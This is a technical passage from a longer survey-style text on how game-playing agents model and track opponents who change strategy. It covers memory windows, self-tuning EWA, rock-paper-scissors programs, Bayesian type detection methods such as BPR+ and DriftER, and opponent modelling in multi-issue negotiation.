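| Last 5 moves | 3 | 16% |
| Last 10 moves | 5 | 9.9% |
| Last 20 moves | 10 | 3.3% |
| Running estimate, a = 0.1 | 7 | about 3.5% |
| Full count of 50 moves | 50 | under 0.2% |

The middle column is based on expected estimates, and in a real match the crossing can come earlier or later. Compared with the full count, the window of 10 avoids about 45 wrong picks when the rival switches. Against a rival who never switches, it makes about one extra wrong pick every ten rounds, so roughly 450 rounds of extra wrong picks would cancel that benefit.

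The running estimate does well in this table. To see why, consider the variance of each estimate, which measures how much it jumps around when the true probability p is constant. A single move has variance p(1−p). Averaging n moves divides this by n. In the running estimate, the variance is p(1−p) times the sum of the squared weights:

a² + a²(1−a)² + a²(1−a)⁴ + … = a / (2−a)

The two estimates are therefore equally noisy when n = 2/a − 1. A running estimate with a = 0.1 is as noisy as a window of 19, but it reaches one half in 7 rounds rather than 10 because it gives the newest moves the most weight. After 19 rounds, however, the window contains no moves from the old habit, while the running estimate still gives them a weight of 13.5 per cent.

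The best length depends on how often the rival changes. Suppose the rival swaps between 70 and 30 per cent heads every L rounds, and the matcher uses a window of n moves, with n odd so that there are no ties and smaller than L. Let w be the chance of a wrong pick when the whole window comes from the current habit. While the window is filling with new moves, the chance of error starts at 1 − w and falls to w. The chance with k new moves and the chance with n − k new moves add up to 1, because heads and tails simply trade places. So the chance of error averages one half over these n + 1 rounds, and it is w in each of the rest:

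expected wrong picks between swaps = (n + 1)/2 + (L − n − 1) × w

The first term is the loss from lag and grows with n. The second is the loss from noise and shrinks with n, because w falls quickly as the window gets longer. Trying each odd n gives the best windows.

| Rounds between swaps | Best window | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 38% |
| 20 | 5 | 26% |
| 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 500 | 31 | 4% |

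When a rival's habits last ten times longer, 500 rounds instead of 50, the best window is only about three and a half times longer. If the rival never changes, counting every past move works best. A full count would earn roughly nothing against a rival who swaps every 50 rounds, because it tends to favour whichever side the rival favoured first and is right only half the time.

These lengths are for a rival with a strong bias. If the rival shows heads 55 per cent of the time, a window of 9 gives the wrong side in 38 per cent of rounds, and a much longer memory is worth the slower response to change. There is no need to react quickly if the rival goes from 90 per cent heads to 60, since the best response is still heads.

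For a rival who drifts, the calculation is similar. Suppose p takes a small random step every round, with a typical size of s. For small a, the noise in a running estimate contributes about a × p(1−p)/2 to the squared error, and the lag contributes about s²/(2a). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

a = s / √(p(1−p))

When p is near one half, the best forgetting rate is 0.1 for a rival whose habits shift by about 5 percentage points per round and 0.02 for one whose habits shift by 1 point.

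### A memory that adjusts itself

An agent rarely knows in advance how often its rival will change. Self-tuning experience-weighted attraction learning, or self-tuning EWA, estimates this during play. The economists Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Juin-Kuan Chong designed it to describe how people learn in games.

The model gives each of the player's own actions a score, called its attraction. After each round, it updates the scores using the payoff that each action earned or would have earned against the rival's move. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, write the update for action i in round t as

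A_i(t) = [φ × N(t−1) × A_i(t−1) + weight × payoff] / N(t)

N(t) = φ × N(t−1) + 1

The weight is 1 for the action the player chose. In games like matching pennies, the weight for an action the player didn't choose is ½ if that action would have done at least as well and 0 otherwise. N measures how much experience the score contains. The probability of choosing action i is proportional to e^(λA_i), where λ sets how strongly the player favours the higher score. Researchers fit λ to the data.

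The number φ controls memory. If φ stays at 1, old payoffs never fade, and if it is 0, only the last round counts. With a constant φ and full weight on every action's payoff, the rule is equivalent in the long run to best-responding, with some randomness, to a running estimate with a = 1 − φ. In self-tuning EWA, φ changes every round:

S = Σ (h_k − r_k)²

φ = 1 − S/2

Here h_k is the share of all the rival's moves that were action k, and r_k is the same share for recent moves only. The sum S is a "surprise index". In games where players don't need to randomise, "recent" means the last move. If a rival makes the same move nine times and then a new one, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for the whole history, and 0 and 1 for the last move. S is therefore 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and φ drops to 0.19. If the rival switches after only one earlier move, φ is 0.75, because two moves are too few to establish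 a habit.

In matching pennies a good player's moves should vary, so the model compares the history with the rival's last two moves. If the history is 70 per cent heads, φ is 0.91 after two heads, 0.96 after one of each and 0.51 after two tails. Two tails therefore remove about half the weight of everything the player had learned. This false alarm occurs in 9 per cent of rounds if the rival stays at 70 per cent heads. If the rival has just switched to 30 per cent, two tails appear in 49 per cent of rounds, so the old scores fade quickly. But h_k counts all past rounds, so two tails will still register as a surprise 50 rounds after the switch, when they have become normal.

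Camerer, Ho and Chong tested the model on seven kinds of game. They fitted each learning model to 70 per cent of the subjects and used it to predict the choices of the rest. With one set of parameters for nearly everything, self-tuning EWA predicted 51 per cent of choices correctly. The older version, in which φ and the other parameters are constants, predicted 49 per cent, a model in which players learn only from the payoffs they receive predicted 46 per cent, and fictitious play with fading memory predicted 40 per cent.

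The advantage almost disappeared in the games most like matching pennies, where the equilibrium requires players to randomise. When Camerer and colleagues fitted the models to those games separately, each predicted 33 to 36 per cent of choices, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. They also invited other researchers to send new data. In the first set they analysed, from a number-guessing game, self-tuning EWA did worse than fictitious play with fading memory.

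Chmura and colleagues ran an independent test with 864 people, each of whom played one of twelve two-action games for 200 rounds. They scored the predictions on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1 and a constant forecast of 50 per cent earns 0.5. Self-tuning EWA had the highest average score, 0.637, and best described 47 per cent of the subjects. But people in this experiment were hard to predict even with the best model, since a forecaster would earn the same score by giving a 57 per cent chance, every time, to the action the person went on to choose.

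The subjects also met a randomly chosen partner each round, without knowing which one. The change detector was therefore following the average behaviour of four people, so the test can't show how well it would track a change in one rival's habits.

When Chmura and colleagues simulated a population made up entirely of self-tuning EWA players, the simulated players chose each action about half the time in most of the games, whereas people strongly favoured one. The researchers suspect that the simulated players were all adjusting to one another's inaccurate histories. A model can evidently predict a real person's moves well and still play unlike that person when it replaces them in a simulation.

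A description of how people learn might still be useful as advice. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, estimated how much more the subjects would have earned by following each model's recommendations. Most of the models would have raised their earnings, and self-tuning EWA would have raised them most.

### Rock-paper-scissors programs

A player can also deal with an unknown rival by running several predictors at once and following the one with the best recent record. Programmers developed this idea in computer rock-paper-scissors, where a match usually lasts 1,000 rounds. Random play is the equilibrium strategy and breaks even against everyone. Darse Billings, who organised the first international competition in 1999, therefore included some deliberately weak programs so that entrants could gain by predicting their rivals.

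Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo* describes the three basic predictors in Dan Egnor's winning program, Iocaine Powder. The first counts the rival's moves, as in fictitious play. The second searches for earlier sequences of play that match the last few rounds and predicts the move the rival made next. The third guesses at random.

Iocaine Powder then allows for a rival who anticipates its prediction. If a predictor's output is rock, the obvious reply is paper. But a rival who foresees paper will play scissors, so the next candidate is rock. A rival who foresees that will play paper, which makes scissors the third candidate. One more step leads back to paper, so three candidates cover every depth of this reasoning. Three more come from applying the same predictor to Iocaine Powder's own moves, in case the rival is using that predictor too.

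After each round, Iocaine Powder works out how every candidate would have done, including those it didn't play. It then chooses the candidate with the best record over the last 1,000, 100 or 10 rounds, using whichever of these horizons has worked best over the whole match. This is a practical way to handle noise and lag, because the program doesn't have to know how often the rival changes. If a stronger program beats all the candidates that try to predict it, random guessing will have the best record, so Iocaine Powder will guess randomly and stop losing much.

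The method assumes that a candidate that has done well lately will keep doing well. *Rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* explains that rivals can exploit this by changing strategy regularly, and that designers respond by giving recent results more weight. This weighting again makes the choice noisier.

Iocaine Powder came third at the second competition, in 2000, according to ICGA's *Roshambo* page. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended Iocaine Powder's design with more predictors. RPSContest, a later website, ranks programs by matches won. Random play wins about half its matches there, and the leaders win 80 to 90 per cent, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

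Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs from the two competitions and had every pair play 1,000 matches. They also tested newer learning methods against the same programs. The table gives each player's wins minus losses per 1,000 rounds, first averaged over all 43 programs and then as its loss to the program that did best against it.

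| Player | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | +288 | 4 |
| PopRL (neural network trained against the 43 programs and a copy of itself) | +258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | +255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | +232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | +201 | 46 |
| SAOL with simple responses to the last round | +165 | 16 |
| SAOL without them | +67 | 35 |
| Regret matching | +48 | 27 |

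Greenberg and Iocaine Powder beat weak programs heavily and lost almost nothing to strong ones. Phasenbott, the runner-up in 1999, also switches to whichever of its strategies is currently most profitable, but one rival beat it by 112. So this kind of switching doesn't by itself make a program safe. Much depends on which strategies the program can switch to, although Lanctot and colleagues didn't test that separately.

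The last three rows separate the effect of forgetting old rounds from the effect of responding to the most recent one. Regret matching favours the moves that would have done better so far, and gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. SAOL, which is designed for changing conditions, scored 19 points more than regret matching. When Lanctot and colleagues gave SAOL six extra options that depend on the last round, such as playing whatever beats the rival's previous move, it gained another 97 points. Many of the programs follow patterns that a tally of moves cannot detect, however many rounds it covers. For example, a program that plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation uses each move exactly a third of the time.

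Strong programs are often predictable too. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network for each program to predict its next move from the last 20 rounds. For the programs that people had entered in the competitions, the networks were right between 48 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The 2022 language model in the table had no training for the game and played whatever beat the move it predicted its rival would make next. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) used the same 43 programs to test strategies that language models write as code.

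Language models can also play defensively. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a prompt designed to make a model's choices properly random kept the model's average score near zero against ten strong programs. Only the programs could see the past moves, but the model's choices had no pattern for them to find.

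## Recognising a rival's type and noticing when it changes

An agent that only tallies its rival's moves starts with no information about the rival, so the tally takes many rounds to become useful. An agent can learn faster if it already knows what kinds of rival it may meet. It keeps a list of static models, called types, that each predict the rival's moves, and during play it revises only its belief about which type it is facing. It can also prepare a good response to each type in advance.

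*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks five ways of coping with a changing opponent by sophistication. An agent can ignore the changes, forget old observations, prepare for particular kinds of opponent, learn new models during play, or reason about what the opponent is thinking. Tallies with a short memory rely on forgetting, while most of the methods below use one or more of the last three approaches.

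### Bayes' rule for types

Suppose a rival in a war game is either aggressive, attacking on 80 per cent of turns, or defensive, attacking on 20 per cent. After each turn, the agent updates its belief in each type with Bayes' rule:

new P(type) = P(move | type) × old P(type) / (sum of the same product over all types)

Here P(move | type) is the probability that a rival of that type would make the move the agent has just seen. With only two types, it is easier to follow the odds. Each attack multiplies the odds in favour of the aggressive type by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each peaceful turn divides them by 4. An agent that starts at even odds and sees five attacks reaches 4⁵, or 1024 to 1. The odds grow this quickly because the two types behave very differently. If they attacked on 60 and 40 per cent of turns, the same five attacks would give odds of only 7.6 to 1.

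This calculation assumes that the rival's type never changes. If the rival turns defensive after those five attacks, the agent needs five peaceful turns to return to even odds. The delay grows the longer the rival has been aggressive. In 50 turns, an aggressive rival typically attacks 40 times and holds back 10 times, so attacks outnumber peaceful turns by 30. If the rival then turns defensive, that lead shrinks by 0.6 per turn on average, so the agent takes about 50 turns to return to even odds. The full count in matching pennies adapted just as slowly.

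The agent can avoid this by allowing for a change. Suppose it assumes a 5 per cent chance that the rival switches type before each turn. If p is its belief in the aggressive type after the last turn, its belief before the next one is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

and it then applies Bayes' rule as before.

| What the agent has seen | Belief in "aggressive", no change allowed | Belief in "aggressive", 5% chance of change |
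|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Five attacks | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Then 1 peaceful turn | 99.6% | 78% |
| 2 peaceful turns | 98.5% | 43% |
| 3 peaceful turns | 94% | 16% |
| 5 peaceful turns | 50% | 3% |

With the 5 per cent allowance, the belief can't rise above 98.3 per cent however many attacks the agent sees, so two peaceful turns in a row are always enough to push it below one half.

Allowing for change causes false alarms. A rival who stays aggressive still holds back on one turn in five, and sometimes on two in a row. Against this rival, the agent favours the wrong type on about 6 per cent of turns, while an agent that rules out change will soon make almost no such mistakes. An allowance of 1 per cent makes false alarms rarer, but it then takes three peaceful turns in a row to flip the belief.

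The agent usually has to guess how often its rival will change. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require the number of changes in advance. It runs a simpler learning program and restarts it with different settings in response to possible changes.

### Learning a new model after each change

Researchers often test methods for handling rivals that change strategy on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. The rivals in these tests switch between three well-known strategies. Bully always defects. Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if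 they didn't. The best response to Bully is to defect every time and earn 1 per round, but an agent can earn 3 per round by cooperating with either of the others.

MDP-CL, from 2014, starts without a list of types. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. The agent plays at random for a set number of rounds and counts the rival's responses in each situation, such as "I defected and the rival cooperated". It uses these counts to build a model of the rival, then computes the best plan against that model. While following the plan, it learns another model from newer rounds and compares the two at regular intervals. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and goes back to random play.

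The method assumes that the rival keeps the same strategy while the agent learns it, and that the designer knows which features of past play the rival responds to. Somebody also has to choose the interval and the threshold.

Even with good settings, MDP-CL can miss a switch. Suppose the agent has learned to defect against Bully, and the rival then switches to Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat copies the agent's defections, so the agent sees the same moves as before and keeps earning 1 point per round when it could earn 3. Researchers call this "shadowing". A single cooperative move would expose the switch, because Tit-for-Tat would return it in the next round. If the rival is still playing Bully, the agent loses 1 point by trying this, but if it discovers Tit-for-Tat, it can earn 2 extra points in almost every remaining round.

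Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore had the agent keep experimenting after it had found a good plan, which they call "drift exploration". They tested it in 1,000-round games in which the rival had a small chance each round of drawing a new strategy from the three. When that chance was 1 per cent, MDP-CL earned 1.84 points per round without drift exploration and 2.05 with it. An agent that knew of every switch as soon as it happened earned 2.33. At 2 per cent, the three figures were 1.70, 1.94 and 2.32.

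The same thing happened in a simple negotiation. A buyer who valued an item at 10 faced a seller who at first insisted on a price of 8, so the buyer learned to offer 8 immediately and gain 2. The seller later became willing to take 6 from a buyer who waited until the third round. An opening offer of 8 still succeeded, so nothing prompted the buyer to try waiting, which would have gained almost 4. Choosing a random action 40 per cent of the time raised the buyer's average gain from 1.73 to 1.80, although slightly fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Choosing randomly 90 per cent of the time lowered the average to 1.39, because the buyer rarely used what it had learned.

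Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that an exploratory move may itself cause a rival to switch to a strategy that is worse for the agent. The rivals in their tests switched on a schedule or at random, so the tests did not measure this risk.

### Counting prediction errors

MDP-CL can detect a change only when it next compares its models. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, a method from the same research group that checks for changes after every step. DriftER records whether its current model predicted the rival's behaviour correctly and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's error rate. If the upper end of that interval rises for n steps in a row, DriftER discards the model and learns a new one.

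A wrong prediction raises the upper end and a correct one lowers it, so with one prediction per step, n wrong predictions in a row trigger the alarm. For the aggressive rival from earlier, the model predicts an attack every turn and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. With n = 3, this triggers the alarm about once every 155 turns. If the rival becomes defensive, the model is wrong 80 per cent of the time, and the alarm comes after about five turns on average.

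Hernandez-Leal and his co-authors prove that DriftER detects switches with high probability, provided that the rival doesn't switch during the learning phase and rarely makes random moves. The second condition matters because, if a rival acts unpredictably half the time, three prediction errors in a row occur about once every 14 turns even without a switch.

Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues tested an earlier version of DriftER in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, using Power TAC, a simulated energy market. A competing broker offered at most 20 for energy until the hundredth time slot and 34 after that. The learning agent could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35. Any of the three highest bids beat the competitor at first, but only 35 did after the switch. In ten games, DriftER took 33.2 time slots on average to detect the switch, while MDP-CL took 85.0.

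DriftER did not earn a higher profit by detecting changes faster. It averaged 253, compared with 261 for MDP-CL, a difference much smaller than the variation between games. The competitor earned more against MDP-CL (254) than against DriftER (229). When the competitor varied its bids at random around the two prices, it earned 306 against MDP-CL and 229 against DriftER, though the two learning agents' own profits were again almost equal.

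Prediction and profit therefore need separate measures. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses one for each in an experiment on twelve small games, with opponents that switch every 200 rounds and sometimes in between. For profit, it measures how much payoff the learner loses in the 100 rounds after a switch, compared with a player who knows the opponent's true probabilities. For prediction, it measures how much worse the learner's predictions are than that player's.

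### Keeping the old responses

An agent that discards its model whenever its rival switches behaviour must relearn the old behaviour if it returns. BPR+, an extension of Bayesian policy reuse, keeps its models and the best response to each. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, designed it to recognise the rival's type from the agent's own rewards. It stores the distribution of rewards expected from each response against each type. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the rival's type from the reward it received, then chooses the response that looks most likely to improve on its current expected reward.

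BPR+ keeps its belief in every type above zero, which has much the same effect as allowing for a change at every turn. In the war game, a floor of 1 per cent would limit the odds to 99 to 1, so four peaceful turns would always be enough to reverse them.

In one test, the rival changed strategy halfway through a 100-round game. BPR+ was given all three possible strategies in advance, but not the timing of the change. It detected a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully within 3 rounds. A version of MDP-CL given the same strategies took more than 30 rounds to reach the best reward, because it explored at random until one of its models fitted perfectly. Across all six possible switches, BPR+ earned 2.23 points per round, the MDP-CL version earned 2.00, and an agent told of the switch immediately earned 2.33.

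The switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat was again the difficult one. Without drift exploration, BPR+ earned 0.99 per round out of a possible 2.0, which means it missed the switch. With exploration, it earned 1.67. For the other five switches, exploring lowered its earnings by at most 0.05 per round.

BPR+ also sometimes mistook Pavlov for Tit-for-Tat, which did no harm, since both cooperate with a player who keeps cooperating. An agent needs to tell two types apart only if they call for different responses. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) describes two ways to choose among stored strategies. One is to train a classifier to identify the opponent. The other is to train the program that chooses the strategy directly on the rewards its choices bring, without requiring it to identify the opponent.

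Rewards are a poor signal when they come rarely, as in a game that pays only at the end. Everett, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Switching Agent Model, or SAM, in 2017. It keeps a running total of how badly the rival's actions fit the assumed type and infers a switch when the total passes a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, extended the idea to rivals who randomise and gave an explicit formula. Their program, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for every type on its list and updates it after each move:

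new error = old error + [1 − P(move | type)] − d

d = α × Σ p(1−p) + (1−α) × (n−1)/n

The amount d keeps ordinary randomness from making the error grow forever. In its formula, p is the probability that the type gives to each of the n possible moves. The sum is the expected error if the type is correct, and (n−1)/n is the expected error if the rival chooses completely at random. The designer sets the strictness, α, between 0 and 1. OPS-DeMo keeps each error between zero and a threshold. When the error of the currently assumed type reaches the threshold, OPS-DeMo switches to the type with the lowest error and uses the stored response to that type.

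For the aggressive type, the sum is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and (n−1)/n is 0.5. If α is 0.9, then d is 0.338. An attack lowers the type's error by 0.138 and a peaceful turn raises it by 0.462. On average, the error falls by 0.018 per turn if the rival is aggressive and rises by 0.342 if it is defensive. If α is 0.99, the error instead falls by 0.002 or rises by 0.358. The program then detects a switch slightly sooner, but false alarms become more likely because the error falls very slowly after an aggressive rival happens to play a run of peaceful turns.

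Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo with a partner instead of an enemy. Two predators on a 10-by-10 grid had to catch two prey. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey its partner was chasing and go after the remaining one. OPS-DeMo scored 90.0 per episode on average. A neural network that had trained with the same switching partner, but saw only the current position, scored 60.1. The result shows that tracking the partner's past moves helps when there are only two types and the program knows both. Mridul and colleagues didn't compare OPS-DeMo with SAM or BPR+, so the test doesn't show whether it detects switches better than they do.

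### Rivals who are also guessing

In most of these tests, the rival changes strategy without regard to what the agent is doing. A rival that also uses BPR, however, guesses the agent's strategy and plays the best response to it, so by the time the agent has identified the rival's strategy, the rival may be about to change it.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, designed Bayes-ToMoP for this situation. It keeps an ordinary belief about which strategy the rival is using and another about which strategy the rival expects from the agent. From the second belief, it works out what a rival using BPR would do next. It then combines this prediction with its ordinary belief, using a weight c between 0 and 1:

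- for the predicted strategy, combined belief = (1 − c) × ordinary belief + c;
- for any other strategy, combined belief = (1 − c) × ordinary belief.

For example, if the ordinary belief in a strategy is 0.2 and c is 0.7, predicting that strategy raises the combined belief to 0.76. The weight increases while the agent's recent win rate holds steady or improves, and decreases when the win rate drops. Bayes-ToMoP needs to know both its own reward and its rival's, but in a zero-sum game it can work out the rival's from its own.

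Yang and colleagues tested it in a simple soccer game on a 7-by-7 grid, where the rival had six strategies that differed in how they approached the goal. The table gives win rates against three kinds of rival. Deep BPR+ is a later version of BPR+ that uses neural networks and also takes account of the rival's moves.

| Player | Rival using BPR | Rival switching at random | Rival alternating between the two |
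|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP loses about one percentage point against rivals who switch at random, because it first has to detect that they aren't reasoning about it. Its large advantage over BPR comes from reasoning exactly one step further than its rival. When two copies of Bayes-ToMoP played each other, neither could exploit the other.

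A rival that learns from its defeats also makes stored responses less reliable. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of a game in which a player and an opponent take turns picking up one or two stones from a pile, and whoever picks up the last stone wins. The player knows a strategy that wins whenever the opponent makes a particular mistake, but each use of it also shows the opponent the mistake. The strategy's past wins can therefore overstate its chance of winning the next game. The expected rewards that BPR+ stores for each response against each type would become too optimistic in the same way. A rival may also imitate a type on purpose to exploit the response that type provokes.

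### When the right type is missing

Bayes' rule compares the types on the list only with one another, so it can make an agent almost certain of a type that fits badly. Suppose the list contains only the aggressive type, which attacks on 80 per cent of turns, and the defensive type, which attacks on 20 per cent, but the rival actually attacks on 60 per cent. After 100 turns with 60 attacks, the odds in favour of "aggressive" are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to 1, but the agent still expects too many attacks.

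If the rival has a 50% chance of attacking each turn, neither type fits it better. But after 100 turns, the numbers of attacks and peaceful turns will typically differ by about 8, which is enough to give odds of 65,000 to 1 in favour of one type, and which type that is depends on luck. Allowing for a change of type prevents such extreme odds, but the agent will then keep detecting changes in a rival that never changes.

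An agent that picks its rival's type from a list needs a separate test of whether any type on the list fits. BPR+ calculates the average probability of the recent rewards under each type. If the average stays below 0.8 for every type over seven rounds, it treats the rival's strategy as unknown and starts to learn it. In one experiment, BPR+ started with Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov on its list, and the rival played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again for 100 rounds each. When Bully first appeared, BPR+ needed about 60 rounds to detect it and learn a response. When Bully returned at round 300, it needed about 3.

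A threshold of 0.8 works well for these strategies because none of them randomises. It would fail in the war game, where even the correct model of an aggressive rival gives the observed moves an average probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agent would keep concluding that it had met a new rival. A lower threshold would have to separate 0.68 from 0.56, the average probability that the aggressive model gives the moves of the rival who attacks 60 per cent of the time, and seven turns are too few to do that reliably.

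Bayes-ToMoP instead starts to learn a new response when its recent win rate falls below a threshold. When Yang and colleagues introduced an unknown strategy at episode 200 of the soccer game, both Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ eventually learned to beat it. Bayes-Pepper, a similar method with a fixed list, did not. A test based on win rates has the advantage of ignoring unknown strategies that the agent already beats, but it can also miss a rival that the agent could be beating by a larger margin.

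Another approach is to train against a varied set of opponents and hope the result carries over to new ones. *PoolFlip* (2025) does this in a cyber-defence simulation and cites earlier findings that such training works best when the new opponent resembles a mixture of those used in training. One method it tested, which trained a series of best responses to particular opponents, carried over less well. The 60 per cent attacker is such a mixture, equivalent to two parts aggressive and one part defensive. An agent that kept its belief in the aggressive type at two thirds would predict this rival's attack rate exactly, but plain Bayesian updating moves towards certainty because it assumes that exactly one type is correct.

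### When the rival changes too quickly

MDP-CL, DriftER and BPR+ all assume that the rival keeps the same strategy while they learn a new model. In the experiment with the unknown Bully, BPR+ had about 40 rounds left to use its new response before the rival changed strategy. If the rival had changed every 50 rounds, BPR+ would have built its model from data on two different strategies, and its plan might not have suited either.

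An agent with a complete list of types can cope with much faster changes, but only up to a point. If it needs 3 rounds to recognise a known type, it plays the wrong response in 3% of rounds when the rival switches every 100 rounds, and in 30% when the rival switches every 10.

The limit also depends on how often the agent updates its belief. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a program that plays the strategy game Lux and has separate responses to aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic opponents. The program weights each response by its belief that the opponent is of that type, and it updates that belief only between matches. If an economic opponent turns aggressive mid-match, the weights stay the same until the match ends, although each response can still react to events on the map.

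BPR likewise updates its belief after a complete episode, which in soccer means after a goal or a draw. In *BSI-PT*, Lee, Huang and colleagues added tracking within each episode to the usual updates between episodes. In their experiments, this method predicted the opponent's strategy more accurately than other versions of BPR and won more often against opponents that chose their strategies in various ways.

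## Estimating what a bargaining partner wants and how far it will concede

The buyer who kept offering 8 to a seller willing to take 6 was negotiating only over price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. When a contract covers several issues, as most do, both sides can gain by learning what the other cares about.

In the usual research setting, two parties take turns making offers. Each offer names a value for every issue, and the other party either accepts it or replies with an offer of its own. If nobody has accepted by the deadline, there is no deal. Both parties know the issues and the possible values, but each knows only its own preferences. Researchers describe these with a utility function, which gives every possible agreement a score from 0 to 1. They usually assume that the score is a weighted sum:

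utility = Σ (weight of the issue × rating of the offered value)

The weights add up to 1, and each rating is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an employer and a job applicant are negotiating salary, days working from home and the starting month. If the applicant cares most about salary and the employer most about an early start, a high salary with an early start may suit both better than a compromise on each issue. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other possible agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. The employer can't look for such agreements without some idea of how much weight the applicant gives each issue and how the applicant rates the options within it.

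The employer also wants to know how far the applicant will concede, which calls for treating old offers differently. The applicant's preferences usually stay the same throughout the session, so an early offer is still good evidence of them at the end. It may even be the best evidence, because many negotiators open with the agreement they would like most. But concession behaviour often changes as the deadline approaches or in response to the other side's offers. Recent offers are then better evidence of the current pace, so it helps to give older ones somewhat less weight.

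A bargaining partner's preferences and its willingness to concede are hard to estimate separately. A concession is an offer that gives the proposer less than its earlier offers did, but an employer negotiating with a job applicant sees only what each offer is worth to the employer. If the applicant agrees to start a month earlier, that may be a large concession or none at all. To measure the concession, the employer needs to know the applicant's preferences, and to infer those from the offers, it needs some assumption about how the applicant concedes.

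### Counting what the partner offers

Frequency models get by with a weak assumption. They give more weight to issues whose values rarely change from one offer to the next, and higher ratings to values that the partner offers often. Suppose the applicant makes these five offers:

| Offer | Salary | Days at home | Starting month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 3 | March |
| 2 | 50,000 | 3 | February |
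| 3 | 50,000 | 2 | March |
| 4 | 50,000 | 3 | January |
| 5 | 45,000 | 3 | February |

A simple version of the model starts every issue with one point and adds a point each time the partner repeats that issue's value in the next offer. Salary stays the same three times, days at home twice, and the starting month never. The issues therefore have 4, 3 and 1 points, and dividing by the total of 8 gives weights of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

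The model rates a value by dividing the number of times that value has appeared by the count of the most common value for that issue. A salary of 50,000 gets 1 and 45,000 gets 0.25. Three days at home get 1 and two days get 0.25. February and March both get 1, and January gets 0.5.

Suppose the employer would be equally happy with two contracts, both starting in January. One pays 45,000 with three days at home, and the other pays 50,000 with two. The model estimates that the first is worth 0.56 to the applicant and the second 0.66, so the employer proposes the second. The employer gives up nothing, and the applicant is more likely to accept.

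Forgetting the earlier offers would have made this estimate wrong. If the employer had kept only the last two offers, salary would have changed once and days at home would have stayed the same. The estimated weights would be 0.25 for salary, 0.5 for days at home and 0.25 for the starting month, and the employer would wrongly conclude that home working mattered most. The applicant held out on salary for four offers, and that evidence was still valid at the end of the session.

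The full count can give the highest weight to an issue the applicant doesn't care about, such as a starting month left at March in every offer. Repeated offers also distort the ratings. If the applicant repeats the fifth offer another 20 times, 45,000 has appeared in 21 offers and 50,000 in only 4, so the model rates the lower salary above the higher one. The three weights also converge, to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, because each repeat adds a point to every issue. A designer can avoid these distortions by counting each distinct offer only once, but that discards the information that the applicant has decided to stand firm.

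### Inferring preferences from an assumed concession

In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) make a stronger assumption, and their agent learns more from each offer. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the partner's utility function, much like a list of types, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Each hypothesis contains a ranking of the issues and a shape for the ratings on each issue. With n issues, the issue of rank r gets the weight

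2r / (n(n + 1))

where the most important issue has rank n. For three issues, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A rating can rise steadily with the value, as salary does for an applicant, or fall steadily, as salary does for an employer. It can also rise to a peak and then fall, as when a buyer wants a particular quantity. The agent can approximate more complicated preferences by spreading its belief over several shapes.

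To update the probabilities, the agent needs to know how likely each offer would be under each hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the partner opens with its favourite agreement and then concedes steadily, so that its offer in round t is worth about

u′ = 1 − 0.05t

to the partner. If a hypothesis puts the value of that offer at u, the probability of the offer under that hypothesis is proportional to

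e^(−(u′ − u)² / 2σ²)

The spread σ says how closely the agent expects the partner to keep to the schedule.

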